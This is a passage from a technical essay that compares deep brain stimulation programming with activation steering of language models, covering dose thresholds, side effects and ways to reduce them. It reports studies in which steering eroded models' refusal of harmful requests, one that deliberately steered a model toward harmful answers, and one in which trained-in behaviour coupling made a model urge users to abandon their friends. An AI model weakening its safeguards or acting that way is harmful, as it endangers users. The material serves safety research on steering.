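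Twenty-three patients took part, and the researchers could compare full motor scores for 19 of them. Their existing settings had been stable for at least four weeks. In a double-blind comparison, these standard settings improved the motor score by a median of 49%, significantly more than the 37% improvement with the program's settings. On the sensor measure that guided the search, the program's settings gave a 38% improvement and the standard settings 30%.

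The program did well on the measure it was optimising and worse on the one that mattered more. Wenzel and colleagues think that relying on a single sensor measure may explain this. Other explanations are possible, including that the researchers used six versions of the program during the trial. In the eight patients who had the last version and complete scores, the two kinds of settings did not differ significantly, but eight patients are too few to show that the settings were equally good.

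The search required testing about 18 settings for each side of the brain and took 1.9 hours per patient. Standard programming had taken about 4.1 hours, but that estimate came from charts and patients' recollections.

*Multiple input algorithm-guided Deep Brain stimulation-programming for Parkinson's disease patients* (Gülke, Juárez Paz and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial of a later version of the program, which used a weighted score combining several symptoms, typically three. In ten new patients, the program's settings improved the motor score by a median of 69.8%, against 66.2% for standard care, but the difference was not significant. These patients responded better to DBS overall than those in the earlier trial, so comparing the two trials does not prove that the combined score made the program better.

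In the second trial, the setting with the best combined score differed from the settings that were best for individual symptoms in 19 of 20 brain hemispheres, so a clinician who optimised for rigidity alone would usually have chosen a different setting. The program's settings and the clinicians' settings stimulated largely different tissue but produced similar results, so many patients may have more than one good setting.

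### The same test in a network

An engineer can follow the monopolar review almost step by step, replacing the hardware check with a software check. The engineer should confirm that α = 0 leaves the output unchanged and that any other α changes the activations at the chosen layer and tokens by exactly αv. Without the second check, a bug that leaves out the vector would look like a layer that does not respond.

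The engineer then raises the dose, α, while holding constant the vector, the steered tokens, the test questions and the way the model picks its words. At each dose, the engineer measures the target behaviour and every preserved behaviour. The table shows invented results for one layer, with a vector of length one and three of the measures from the indication for sycophancy. Under that indication, the model could give up at most 20% of its correct answers when a user objects, agreement with true statements could fall by at most 2 points, and refusals of harmful requests could fall by at most 1 point.

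| α | Correct answers given up | Fall in agreement with true statements (points) | Fall in refusal of harmful requests (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 31% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 19% | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 13% | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 10% | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 9% | 4 | 1 |

The effect threshold is 3, the first dose that meets the 20% requirement. The side-effect threshold is 6, the first dose that breaks a limit.

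Unlike the threshold for a muscle contraction, this side-effect threshold depends on where the engineer sets the limit. If the limit for true statements were 1 point instead of 2, the threshold would be 5. An engineer who sets the limits after seeing the table can therefore make the window wider or narrower, which is another reason to write the indication first.

Engineers can test all the doses at once instead of raising the dose step by step. They can also go well past the first side effect, which a clinician should not do with a patient. Those higher doses are worth testing because the curve may change direction there.

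The closest equivalent to a rigidity test is a measurement that takes seconds, such as the probability of one particular answer. It can show roughly where a layer starts to respond. But CLOVER-DBS is a reason not to choose the final dose this way, and the engineer should run the full list of measures at the doses around both thresholds.

### What the dose–response curves look like

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) studies a simplified language model in which each concept is a separate set of words. It proves that when this model is steered with a mean-difference vector, the probability of the target concept rises with α along an S-shaped curve, changing little at first, then climbing, then leveling off.

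They also studied the damage, using cross-entropy, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. For small doses, the increase is

$$\Delta \text{CE}(\alpha) \approx c\,\alpha^2,$$

where c is zero or positive and depends on the model and the vector. There is no term in α alone, so very small doses cost almost nothing, but doubling a small dose quadruples the damage. For example, if α = 1 adds 0.01 to the cross-entropy, α = 2 adds about 0.04 and α = 3 about 0.09. The damage starts as soon as α leaves zero, so a side-effect threshold is always the point where gradually growing damage crosses a limit.

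At very large doses, the damage levels off because the model's predictions no longer depend on the prompt. Just before a transformer predicts a word, it normalises the activation, rescaling it to a standard size. When αv is much larger than everything else in the residual stream, only its direction remains after the rescaling, so the model makes the same predictions for every prompt.

Experiments on eleven models with twelve concepts mostly agreed with the theory. All the models showed the U-shaped rise in cross-entropy around zero and the plateau at large doses. Most of the concept curves were S-shaped. The exceptions included cases where strong steering made punctuation marks the most likely next tokens.

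The cross-entropy result is an average over ordinary text, so an engineer cannot use it to predict whether steering will damage a particular preserved behaviour. According to the theory, the dose at which a word becomes most likely also varies by prompt. A threshold measured on a set of prompts is therefore an average too, and some prompts will need a higher dose while others will tolerate only a lower one.

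In AxBench, Wu and colleagues tested every concept at 14 strengths. With every steering method, the answers became less relevant to the instructions as the strength increased. The concept's presence in the answers mostly kept rising with strength in later layers, but in earlier layers it rose and then fell. An engineer who tested an early layer at only one high strength might conclude that steering there has no effect, when a lower strength would have worked.

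*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) shows how quickly steering can go from being too weak to making a model incoherent. The researchers steered Qwen3.5-27B toward harmful answers at layers 0 to 15 together, and counted an answer as a success only if it was both harmful and coherent. At α = 1, all 313 answers were coherent but only one was a success. Only 20% of the answers were coherent at α = 3, and only 1% at α = 5. The success rate alone would not distinguish a dose that is too weak from one that makes the answers incoherent.

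Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early attempt to find a usable range. The researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and politics, at strengths from −20 to 20. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, held up fairly well between about −5 and 5 and dropped sharply outside that range. The range was the same for all 29 features, which surprised the researchers.

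But this was only the range in which the model kept its general knowledge. Turning up a feature for gender bias awareness within that range raised the model's age bias score by 13%. If age bias had been on the list of behaviours to preserve, that feature's side-effect threshold could well have been below 5.

*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports more variation between targets in a model steered toward seven types of question. The match with the target improved with the dose for all seven, though fluency fell at high doses. The best match ranged from about 0.6 for one type to above 0.9 for four others. If the effect threshold is the lowest dose at which the match reaches 0.8, a target that levels off at 0.6 has no threshold.

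The curve also depends on how the engineer applies the vector. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found that text quality worsened as the coefficient rose for a uniform push at layer 32 of Qwen3.6-27B. Two methods that control the change in activations more closely did not show the same decline, so the engineer should not reuse one method's thresholds for another.

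Sometimes a site has no usable dose, because damage begins at a lower dose than the required benefit. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviours. The average coherence score was 49.3 for steering and about 88 for prompting. Steering matched or beat prompting for personality traits but did much worse at imitating public figures. An engineer who finds no usable dose at any layer can try to create one by reducing off-target effects, but should also reconsider whether to steer.

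### Finding the thresholds with fewer tests

A full sweep at every layer can be expensive when another model has to grade each answer. Heyman and Vandeputte used a binary search to find the coefficient that brings a model's coherence down to a chosen level. They started with the range from 0 to 10 and tested the middle. If the text was more coherent than the target, they searched the upper half next, and otherwise the lower half. Ten halvings reduce the range to

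$$\frac{10}{2^{10}} \approx 0.01.$$

Finding the same point with equal steps of 0.01 could take up to a thousand tests.

The method assumes that coherence falls steadily as the dose rises and that each measurement is reliable. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, the measurements were unreliable because answers tended to be either mostly on topic or completely derailed. To find the dose at which a judge's average score fell to 30 out of 100, the researchers used a probabilistic version of the search, which treats each result as evidence about where the threshold lies instead of ruling out half of the range at once. They had to search separately for each feature because the thresholds differed so much.

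An average of 30 can hide the split between good and derailed answers, so an engineer should also record the share of failed answers. A binary search tests only a few points, so it works best after a coarse sweep has shown the general shape of the curve.

### When the setting changes

Thresholds measured in ordinary chat may not hold when the same model works as an agent, carrying out a task in several steps with software tools. Pinto (*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, 2026) steered six models to refuse requests more or less often and measured the whole dose–response curve in both settings. Pinto then compared the midpoints, the doses that produced half of the full effect.

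For Qwen2.5-7B, steered toward refusing, the midpoint was 33.0 in chat and 20.6 in the agent setting. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 4.8 in chat and 5.9 in the agent setting. A dose that works in chat could therefore be too strong for one agent and too weak for another. Pinto tried to predict these shifts but failed on new models, so for now the engineer has to measure the curve again in the setting where people will use the model.

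Comparing chat and agent settings at a single dose would have been misleading. For the same Qwen model, steering had about ten times as much effect in the agent setting as in chat at one dose, and slightly less at another. At weaker doses, the agent had begun to respond while the chat model had hardly changed, and at stronger doses both were close to their full effect.

Pinto required at least five doses in each setting, covering at least a fourfold range that included the midpoint, but this did not prevent every error. When Pinto steered OLMo-2-7B toward refusing, the agent's response was almost complete at a dose of 30 and had vanished by 43 because the text had broken down. A curve fitted to all the points put the agent's midpoint 20.4 units above the chat midpoint, but measured by the dose at which each response first passed halfway, it was 3.6 units below. The fitted curve was wrong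 because it treated the breakdown as part of the normal response. This error is easier to see in a plot of the raw points than in a table of fitted midpoints. Pinto excluded this case from the main results.

### Comparing the windows of two layers

Engineers cannot compare raw steering coefficients as easily as a clinician can compare two contacts in milliamperes. For one steering method, *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) takes coefficient ranges from earlier work that run from 3–4 for Mistral-7B to 20–23 for Falcon-7B, although the models are about the same size.

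The same problem affects the choice between two layers of one model, as this example with invented numbers shows. The steering vectors at both layers have length one. Layer 16, from the table of doses above, has thresholds of 3 and 6 and a median activation size of 20. Layer 22 has thresholds of 4 and 12 and a median activation size of 80.

If E is the effect threshold, S the side-effect threshold and n the median size of the activations, there are at least three ways to measure the window:

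$$\text{raw width} = S - E, \qquad \text{relative width} = \frac{S-E}{n}, \qquad \text{threshold ratio} = \frac{S}{E}.$$

| Measure | Layer 16 | Layer 22 | Preferred layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw width | 6 − 3 = 3 | 12 − 4 = 8 | 22 |
| Relative width | 3/20 = 0.15 | 8/80 = 0.10 | 16 |
| Threshold ratio | 6/3 = 2 | 12/4 = 3 | 22 |

Layer 22 is better by two measures and layer 16 by the other. Which layer has the lower effect threshold also depends on the measure. Layer 16's threshold is lower as a coefficient (3, compared with 4 for layer 22), but layer 22's is lower as a push relative to the stream (0.05, compared with 0.15 for layer 16). An engineer who chooses the measure after seeing these results could justify either layer, so the measure has to be chosen beforehand.

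Relative width corrects for the size of the stream, but it does not always make doses equivalent. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), the force of a given coefficient grew with the size of the activations, which was about 75 at layer 22 of the smaller model and 188 at layer 24. The same coefficients therefore pushed about 2.5 times as hard at layer 24. The text became incoherent there, even though the push relative to the stream was about the same at both layers.

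Rescaling the vector or dividing by the size of the stream doesn't change the threshold ratio, because it multiplies both thresholds by the same number. For a similar reason, Pinto used the logarithm of the dose to compare models with very different scales.

The ratio also determines how large a proportional error in the dose the engineer can tolerate. At layer 22, a dose of √(4 × 12) ≈ 6.9 could fall by 42% or rise by 73% before reaching a threshold. At layer 16, a dose of √(3 × 6) ≈ 4.2 could fall by only 29% or rise by only 41%. If the size of the stream varies between prompts, proportional errors are likely, which favours layer 22.

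When the effect threshold is close to zero, a small error in measuring it changes the ratio a lot. Thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5 give a ratio of 5, but if the first threshold is really 0.2, the ratio is only 2.5. Raising the dose in small steps at the low end reduces this problem.

An engineer could also compare layers without using units of dose, by finding which layer gives the most benefit at an equal level of damage, much as Heyman and Vandeputte compared steering methods at the same level of coherence. This suits a developer who wants as much of the effect as possible, while the threshold ratio suits one who needs a fixed improvement and a good margin of safety.

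### Reporting both thresholds for every site

Engineers should report the effect threshold and the side-effect threshold for every layer they test, including the ones they reject. If readers also have the length of the vector and the median size of the activations, they can calculate any of the measures above and see whether the choice of layer depends on the measure. They can also see whether the chosen layer was clearly better than the rest or only slightly ahead of several others, in which case its lead may be due to chance.

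The report should include the doses tested, the setting, and the behaviour that set each side-effect threshold, because a fall in refusals of harmful requests is more serious than a fall in fluency. If a layer never reached one of the thresholds, the entry should record this with the highest dose tested, for example "no effect up to α = 40". Leaving the layer out would make it look untested.

Results from rejected layers are also useful for judging selectors and for finding a replacement if the chosen layer later causes trouble. A clinician with a complete monopolar review can look up the second-best contact instead of starting again. An engineer with a complete record could look up the second-best layer, after checking that the old thresholds still hold.

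## Finding and reducing off-target effects

When stimulation causes a side effect, the clinician learns from both its type and the amplitude at which it starts. The type often shows which way the current has spread, and so which setting to try next. Engineers rarely get such a clear clue from a language model, so they have to look for side effects by measuring many behaviours.

### What side effects show about the current

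The table lists more side effects and the likely source of each, based on *Deep Brain Stimulation Programming for Movement Disorders*.

| Side effect | Where the current has probably gone | Position relative to the nucleus |
|---|---|---|
| Pulling of the facial muscles | Internal capsule | Outer side and front |
| Tingling on the opposite side of the body | Medial lemniscus | Below and behind |
| Both eyes turning to one side | Eye-movement fibres in the internal capsule | Outer side, toward the front |
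| One eye turning, double vision | Fibres of the third cranial nerve | Inner side and below |
| Nausea and heavy sweating | Hypothalamus and red nucleus | Inner side and front |
| Mania | The nucleus's own lower and inner parts | Inside it |

If tingling persists, the clinician can switch to a higher contact, as long as it still relieves the patient's symptoms. Muscle contractions are harder to avoid this way because the internal capsule runs alongside the nucleus. A directional lead may help by sending current away from the capsule.

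Some side effects have several possible sources. About a quarter of patients who receive stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus develop slurred speech. If the speech sounds strained, the current has probably reached the internal capsule, on the outer side of the nucleus. But slurring can also come from stimulating fibres above the nucleus on its inner side, or the nucleus itself. A clinician who guesses the wrong source may move the current toward the structure causing the problem.

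Other side effects are not caused by the current. Patients whose doctors cut their dopamine drugs too quickly can become apathetic and depressed, sometimes weeks later. Many patients also find it harder to produce words quickly, whether the stimulator is on or off. Some researchers attribute this to the surgery, because the lead may pass through the caudate nucleus, but the evidence is mixed. Switching the stimulator off for a while can help distinguish these side effects from those caused by stimulation.

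### Mood and the lower part of the nucleus

The patient described earlier, who became depressed within five seconds of stimulation at the lowest contact, is an unusually clear case. Most mood changes develop more slowly, while medication and daily life are also changing.

Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Sweet spot mapping and structural connectivity in subthalamic stimulation*, studied 56 patients in Nanjing. Six months after surgery, the median depression score had fallen from 10 to 6 and the median anxiety score from 7.5 to 5.5. Patients with lower active contacts tended to improve more on both scores. The researchers also mapped a sweet spot for mood in the lower central part of the subthalamic nucleus. Only the spot on the left side remained significant after they corrected for the large number of points tested.

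This seems to conflict with the table above, which links the lower and inner parts of the nucleus to mania. The two findings could both be true if stimulation there raises mood, which would help a depressed patient but could make another manic. The study measured anxiety and depression but not mania, so it cannot confirm this explanation or rule it out.

The evidence for the mood map is also fairly weak. The correlations between contact height and improvement ranged from 0.29 to 0.41 in size, so height explained at most 17% of the variation. The study had no comparison group, and the patients were also moving better and taking 69% less medication, either of which could affect mood. Even if the map is right, it shows average improvement, so it could mark a region as good even though a few patients stimulated there become seriously ill.

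### What clinicians do about side effects

Clinicians often wait first, since some side effects fade while stimulation continues. If one persists, they can try the following remedies, roughly in this order.

| Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|
| Check the lead's position on a scan | Another scan, if the team has no suitable one |
| Lower the amplitude | Less relief if the dose falls below the effect threshold |
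| Use another contact | The new contact may work less well |
| Reshape the field with a bipolar setting | Higher energy use |
| Alternate rapidly between two contacts with different settings (interleaving) | Probably a shorter battery life, and a maximum frequency of 125 Hz |
| Shorten the pulses | A higher amplitude, and only some generators allow it |
| Lower the frequency to 60–80 Hz | Often worse control of tremor |
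| Reposition the lead | Another operation |

The evidence for these remedies is uneven. Support for interleaving comes mainly from case reports and small case series. Lower frequencies improved walking and speech in some studies but not in others, and in one study the benefit did not last.

The evidence for shorter pulses is stronger. *Deep Brain Stimulation Programming for Movement Disorders* cites Reich and colleagues, who found that cutting the pulse width from 60 to 30 microseconds widened the therapeutic window by 182% on average, while lengthening it to 120 microseconds narrowed the window by 46%. The likely reason is that short pulses have less effect on the thick motor fibres of the internal capsule but still activate the fibres whose stimulation relieves symptoms. A separate trial with 15 patients also found a wider window at 30 microseconds, with no meaningful loss of benefit.

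Part of the 182% comes from the choice of units. The average amplitude needed to relieve rigidity rose from 1.6 to 2.9 mA, or by a factor of 1.8. If the side-effect threshold had risen by the same factor, the window would have been 81% wider in milliamperes, but the clinician would have had no more room for proportional errors in the dose. The threshold ratio from the previous section corrects for this. For a window of 1 mA at 60 microseconds, the averages give

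$$\frac{S}{E} = \frac{1.6+1.0}{1.6} \approx 1.6 \ \text{at 60 μs}, \qquad \frac{2.9+2.8}{2.9} \approx 2.0 \ \text{at 30 μs}.$$

The improvement is therefore real, but smaller than the 182% suggests.

The higher amplitude probably also uses more energy. If the resistance is unchanged, the energy of a pulse is proportional to the pulse width times the square of the current, so the averages imply about 64% more energy per pulse. The review states that the energy fell, which does not fit these figures. The charge per pulse did fall, from 96 to 87 nanocoulombs.

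### Side effects in language models

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues tried to make a small model, Phi-3 Mini, refuse more harmful requests. They used a sparse autoencoder to find features that were active when the model refused to explain how to make a firebomb. They then held one of these features at a fixed high value, the dose. The table compares two doses with a system prompt that told the model to consider safety. All figures are percentages.

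| Measure | Unsteered | Safety prompt | Feature at 10 | Feature at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 58.3 | 69.5 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
| Harmless requests refused | 6.0 | 18.1 | 40.6 | 68.4 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8 | 68.0 | 58.6 | 36.0 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 65.0 | 67.2 | 60.1 | 53.8 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5 | 83.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 |

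Unsurprisingly, the steered model refused more harmless requests, but its loss of knowledge and mathematical ability is harder to explain. The researchers found no refusals in its answers to the knowledge and math tests. On the multiple-choice questions, it picked option C much more often than the other options.

Steering a feature for philosophy, which has no obvious link to safety, also reduced accuracy, sometimes by more than steering refusal did. The damage therefore seems to come from this way of steering and not from refusal in particular. O'Brien and colleagues chose layer 6 because their autoencoder trained best there, so steering at another layer might have caused less damage.

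Tests of ability can also look fine while other behaviours change. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark first called SteeringControl, tested five steering methods on three models with 18 datasets. They steered refusal, hallucination or bias and measured what happened to everything else. Their summary measure of side effects, which they call entanglement, is

$$\text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{d=1}^{K}\left(y'_d - y_d\right)^2},$$

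where $y_d$ and $y'_d$ are the scores on dataset d before and after steering, and K is the number of datasets outside the steered area.

Entanglement was below 2% for reasoning in every case. It was highest for social behaviours, such as sycophancy, and for moral and political judgments, where it exceeded 10% on Llama-3.1-8B and reached about 5% on the other two models. Testing only reasoning would have missed most of the side effects.

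A single summary figure can also be the same for very different off-target effects. Entanglement is 10 points if steering changes one of four scores by 20 points and leaves the others alone, and it is also 10 points if all four scores change by 10. Because the formula squares the changes, improvements raise the figure just as losses do.

The individual side effects were often hard to predict. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma-2-2B's political answers to the left and Llama-3.1-8B's to the right. Steering against bias changed how often Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-7B hallucinated. The refusal experiments made the models refuse less, so making a model refuse more may have different side effects. Steering can weaken safeguards unrelated to its target, so every list of behaviours to preserve should include refusing harmful requests.

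One test of refusal may not be enough. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) studied a method that adds a persona vector to a model during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. The idea is that the model does not need to learn an unwanted trait from the training data if the vector already supplies it. Supporters had recommended the method because it preserves general knowledge, and knowledge scores in the study varied by at most 2.1 points as the dose changed.

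Refusal changed much more. With a hallucination vector, the share of successful attacks on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 72.3% to 4.4%, although hallucination remained common. Testing only knowledge and hallucination would have missed this welcome side effect. Part of the improvement may have restored refusal that fine-tuning on the hallucination data had weakened.

Tests of a sycophancy vector gave conflicting results. On Llama-3.1-8B, successful attacks rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on one test, while compliance with unsafe requests fell from 8.5% to about 6.5% on another. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so these small differences may be partly noise. The hallucination vector had a much larger effect, which appeared in all three models.

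### Forecasting which behaviours will change

Clinicians can work out where current has spread because they know the anatomy. Engineers have no comparable map of a neural network, but *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* comes closest to providing one. It found that steering one behaviour significantly changed about 22 to 33 of the other 66, depending on the model. The median change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. Steering in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, so the side effects depended on the content of the vectors.

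One pattern explained about 64% of the variation. Steering tended to make answers either terser or longer and more explanatory. Many other scores changed along with this, so it makes sense to check the length and detail of answers early, whatever the target.

The effects were also asymmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering toward admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Similarity between two vectors is symmetric, so it cannot predict both results. Similarity to the refusal direction also did not predict the effect on refusal, so a vector with little similarity to that direction may still weaken refusal.

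The researchers therefore tried to account for what later layers do. From ordinary text, they learned a matrix W that predicts the activations a few layers later, and a probe $r_j$ that detects each behaviour there. The predicted effect of vector v on behaviour j is

$$\hat M_j = r_j \cdot (Wv).$$

Ignoring W can reverse the forecast. For example, take the politeness vector v = (2, 1) and a probe r = (1, −1). Their dot product is r · v = 1, which suggests that steering will increase the behaviour. But if the later layers leave the first coordinate alone and add it to the second, the vector becomes Wv = (2, 3). Then r · (Wv) = −1, so the forecast is a decrease.

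For the largest predicted effects, the method got the direction of change right 68 to 78% of the time, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. It was less useful for predicting the size of an effect, because some behaviours are easy to disturb whatever the engineer steers, and knowing which ones gave better predictions than the method did. Like a brain map, the method can help an engineer decide what to test first, but it gets the direction wrong too often to justify skipping a test.

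### Changing the dose or the layer

Lowering the dose is the simplest remedy, because the engineer can keep the same vector and layer. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, reducing the feature's value from 12 to 10 raised the knowledge score by 22.6 points and the mathematics score by 34.4. Refusals of harmful requests fell by only 5.4 points. Even at the lower dose, the model scored worse on every test of ability than it did without steering.

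To try another layer, the engineer has to find both thresholds again. Siu and colleagues reduced this work with a filter. For each layer and dose, they used KL divergence to measure how much steering changed the model's next-word probabilities on ordinary instructions. They discarded every setting with an average divergence above 0.1 and chose the most effective of the rest. Without the filter, steering was more effective against refusal and hallucination, but side effects often more than doubled.

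This filter takes little effort because nobody has to grade answers. It uses only one prediction per prompt, so it could miss a change that appears later in an answer. The filtered settings in *SteeringSafety* still clearly affected social behaviour.

### Removing what two directions share

If a steering vector overlaps with the direction of a preserved behaviour, the engineer can subtract the overlap. For a direction u, the corrected vector is

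$$v' = v - \frac{u\cdot v}{u\cdot u}\,u.$$

In the politeness example, v was (2, 1) and the direction for formal vocabulary was u = (0, 1). The corrected vector is (2, 0), which no longer changes the reading for formal vocabulary at that layer. But if formal vocabulary helps make an answer polite, the correction also removes some of the intended effect.

Experiments have found that removing components can weaken the intended steering effect. Ye and colleagues removed from their answer-based vectors the component that they thought made the model carry out the behaviour. On Gemma-2-9B, steering success fell from 28.1% to 20.8%. They did this to test their explanation, but an engineer could remove something equally useful by accident. In *Don't Lose Focus* (2026), removing directions that accounted for as little as 20% of the variation in one part of the attention mechanism preserved ordinary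 performance but largely eliminated the steering effect.

Removing the overlap may also fail to stop the side effect. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* cites earlier work in which steering vectors still interfered with other behaviours after researchers made them perpendicular to each other. Engineers can also only correct for side effects that somebody has noticed. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about fictional characters, such as one who explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. This training alone produced neither behaviour. When the researchers then trained a model only to explain science in the duck's style, it also began urging users to drift away from their friends.

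Steering toward one behaviour could bring out the other in the same way. Making the model unlearn the second behaviour could prevent this, but an engineer would first have to know which behaviour to remove. The experiment shows that a harmful behaviour can be absent from every test of the unsteered model and still appear under steering. It does not show how common such links between behaviours are, because the researchers created them on purpose.

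Another approach is to keep the target direction but choose the least disruptive way of moving along it. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, fix how closely the new activation x must align with the target and then minimise

$$(x-h)^\top\, \Sigma\, (x-h),$$

where Σ records how strongly the model's activations on ordinary text use each direction. If Σ gives one direction a weight of 9 and another a weight of 1, an equal change costs nine times as much in the first. The method therefore makes more of the change in directions that the model uses less.

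On Gemma-2-9B, ordinary vector addition reduced performance by 10 to 20% when it succeeded on 30 to 40% of prompts. The new method was up to 20% more accurate at the same success rate and added 0.9 to 4% overhead to running the model. These tests measured ability, so an engineer would still have to check social behaviour and refusal.

### Steering only on relevant inputs

A model that needs steering on a few kinds of prompt does not need it on all the others. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, add a second vector c, which represents the kind of prompt that should trigger steering. The software projects the activation onto c and steers only if the activation is similar enough to its projection:

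$$h' = \begin{cases} h + \alpha v & \text{if } \cos(h,\ \text{proj}_c\, h) > \theta,\\ h & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For c = (1, 0), the activation (3, 1) has a similarity of 0.95 and (1, 3) has 0.32, so with a threshold of θ = 0.8, only the first would be steered. In one of the paper's examples, a refusal vector without this gate made a small model refuse to name two countries that use the euro. With the gate, the model answered, but it incorrectly listed the European Union as the first country.

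The benefit depends on how accurately the gate detects relevant prompts. Suppose that 1% of prompts are relevant, and that the gate opens for 95% of these and for 2% of the rest. Out of 10,000 prompts, it opens for 95 relevant ones and 198 irrelevant ones. About two thirds of the steered prompts did not need steering, but the other 9,702 irrelevant prompts are unaffected.

Siu and colleagues found that gating usually gave a better trade-off between effectiveness and side effects than steering every prompt without their filter. For refusal, gating was about as effective as this unfiltered steering, and its side effects were close to those of the filtered settings. It worked poorly for bias because the prompts about bias resembled the ordinary prompts used to set the gate, so the gate opened too often. Gating also left serious side effects in some cases. Steering Llama-3.1-8B against one type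 of hallucination made the model more biased and led it to refuse fewer harmful requests, even with the gate.

A gate cannot protect a behaviour that occurs on the same inputs as the target behaviour. In the indication for sycophancy, the model should resist unsupported objections but correct itself when the user supplies evidence. A gate that opens whenever a user objects would steer both kinds of conversation. The engineer would need a gate that detects evidence, or a vector that does not affect legitimate corrections.

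Some methods vary the strength of steering instead of switching it on and off. *AlphaSteer* (2025) learns a transformation that steers strongly on harmful prompts and hardly at all on harmless ones. In its own tests, ordinary performance held up as the overall steering strength increased. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), which presents a rival method that sets the strength separately for each token, found a worse trade-off for AlphaSteer on all three models it compared, especially Qwen 2.5 7B. Developers have a reason to favour their own method, so neither result is as convincing as an independent one would be.

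### Keeping activations within their usual range

In-Distribution Steering, or IDS, limits the dose for each activation separately. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, first collect activations from prompts on which the model already shows the desired behaviour. They then measure how far a new activation lies from this group, using a distance d that counts a deviation as larger in directions where the group varies little. The coefficient is the largest one that keeps the steered activation within a limit ε:

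$$\alpha = \max\{\alpha : d(h+\alpha v) \le \varepsilon\}.$$

They set ε so that 95% of the group falls within it. If no coefficient can bring the activation within ε, they use the one that brings it closest.

In one dimension, suppose the group has a mean of 5, the limit is a distance of 2, and v = 2. An activation of 1 can move up to 7, so α = 3. An activation of 4 starts closer to 7, so α = 1.5.

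Vogels and colleagues tested IDS on free-form answers from six models. They scored each method by the share of unwanted answers it corrected, with a negative score if it made the answers worse overall. Averaged over the models, IDS scored about 0.55, compared with 0.32 for a fixed coefficient of 1 and 0.27 for one of 1.5. Its text was slightly less natural, with an average perplexity of 4.7, against 4.3 and 4.6 for the fixed coefficients.

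Part of this advantage may come from IDS's larger total dose. On Gemma-2-2B, its average coefficient over all layers and tokens was 0.12 to 0.33, compared with 0.08 for the fixed coefficient of 1. The lower score at a fixed coefficient of 1.5 is some evidence that a larger fixed dose would not have matched IDS, but two fixed doses are too few to be sure. The researchers measured only one side effect, perplexity. A model can become more biased or less willing to refuse even when its activations stay within their usual range, so IDS needs the same broad tests as any other method.

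### How rare a failure a test can rule out

The indication for sycophancy allows scores on most preserved behaviours to fall by one or two points. That margin is too large for a severe failure, such as encouraging a user's suicidal thoughts. A developer may want evidence that steering causes such a failure in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

Suppose that an engineer samples 3,000 independent conversations with the steered model and finds no failures. As with the 16 true and false claims earlier, the 95% upper limit is the failure rate p at which this result would have only a 5% chance:

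$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001.$$

The test therefore gives an upper limit of about 0.1% on the failure rate. When a large number of samples contains no failures, the limit is roughly 3 divided by that number. One failure among the 3,000 samples would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

A failure limit of 0.1% would still allow up to 1,000 failures a day in a product that handles a million conversations a day.

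The calculation also assumes that the samples are independent. If the engineer generates ten answers to each of 300 prompts, the ten answers to a prompt may all succeed or fail together. In the worst case, the test contains only 300 independent samples, and the limit rises to about 1%. Even with independent samples, the limit doubles from 0.1% to 0.2% if the grader misses half of all failures.

Most importantly, the limit applies only to the distribution of inputs the engineer sampled from. If 1% of conversations involve a user in crisis, a random sample of 3,000 contains about 30 of them. If the engineer finds no failures in the whole sample, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1% for all users but 9.5% for users in crisis. To reach 0.1% for users in crisis, the engineer would need about 3,000 conversations with them. No random sample gives a limit for people who deliberately search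 for prompts that make the model fail, so the engineer has to test for those attacks separately.

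## Showing that the benefit comes from the chosen site

A setting can pass every test so far and still work for a different reason than its designer believes. A patient may feel better because of the operation itself, and a vector may reduce sycophancy only because it disturbs the model. A designer who is wrong about why one site worked has a poor basis for choosing the next.

### What can look like a benefit

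Inserting the lead can relieve symptoms for a while without any current. Patients also expect the surgery to help, which can affect how they feel and how they answer questions. Doctors often change a patient's drugs after the operation. Symptoms also fluctuate on their own. If a patient's depression score varies between 24 and 36 around an average of 30, and surgery happens when the score is 36, a return to the average looks like a 17% improvement.

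In a sham-controlled trial, surgeons implant the device in every patient, but clinicians switch it on in only some of them, whom they pick at random. Suppose that insertion lowers the average depression score by 2 points, expectation by 5, natural recovery by 3 and the current by 4. If these effects simply add up,

$$\text{active} - \text{sham} = (2+5+3+4) - (2+5+3) = 4.$$

The subtraction works only if both groups have the same expectations, so neither the patients nor their raters should know who is receiving current. This is called blinding. Medication changes must not differ between the groups either, which is simplest to ensure by forbidding them during the trial.

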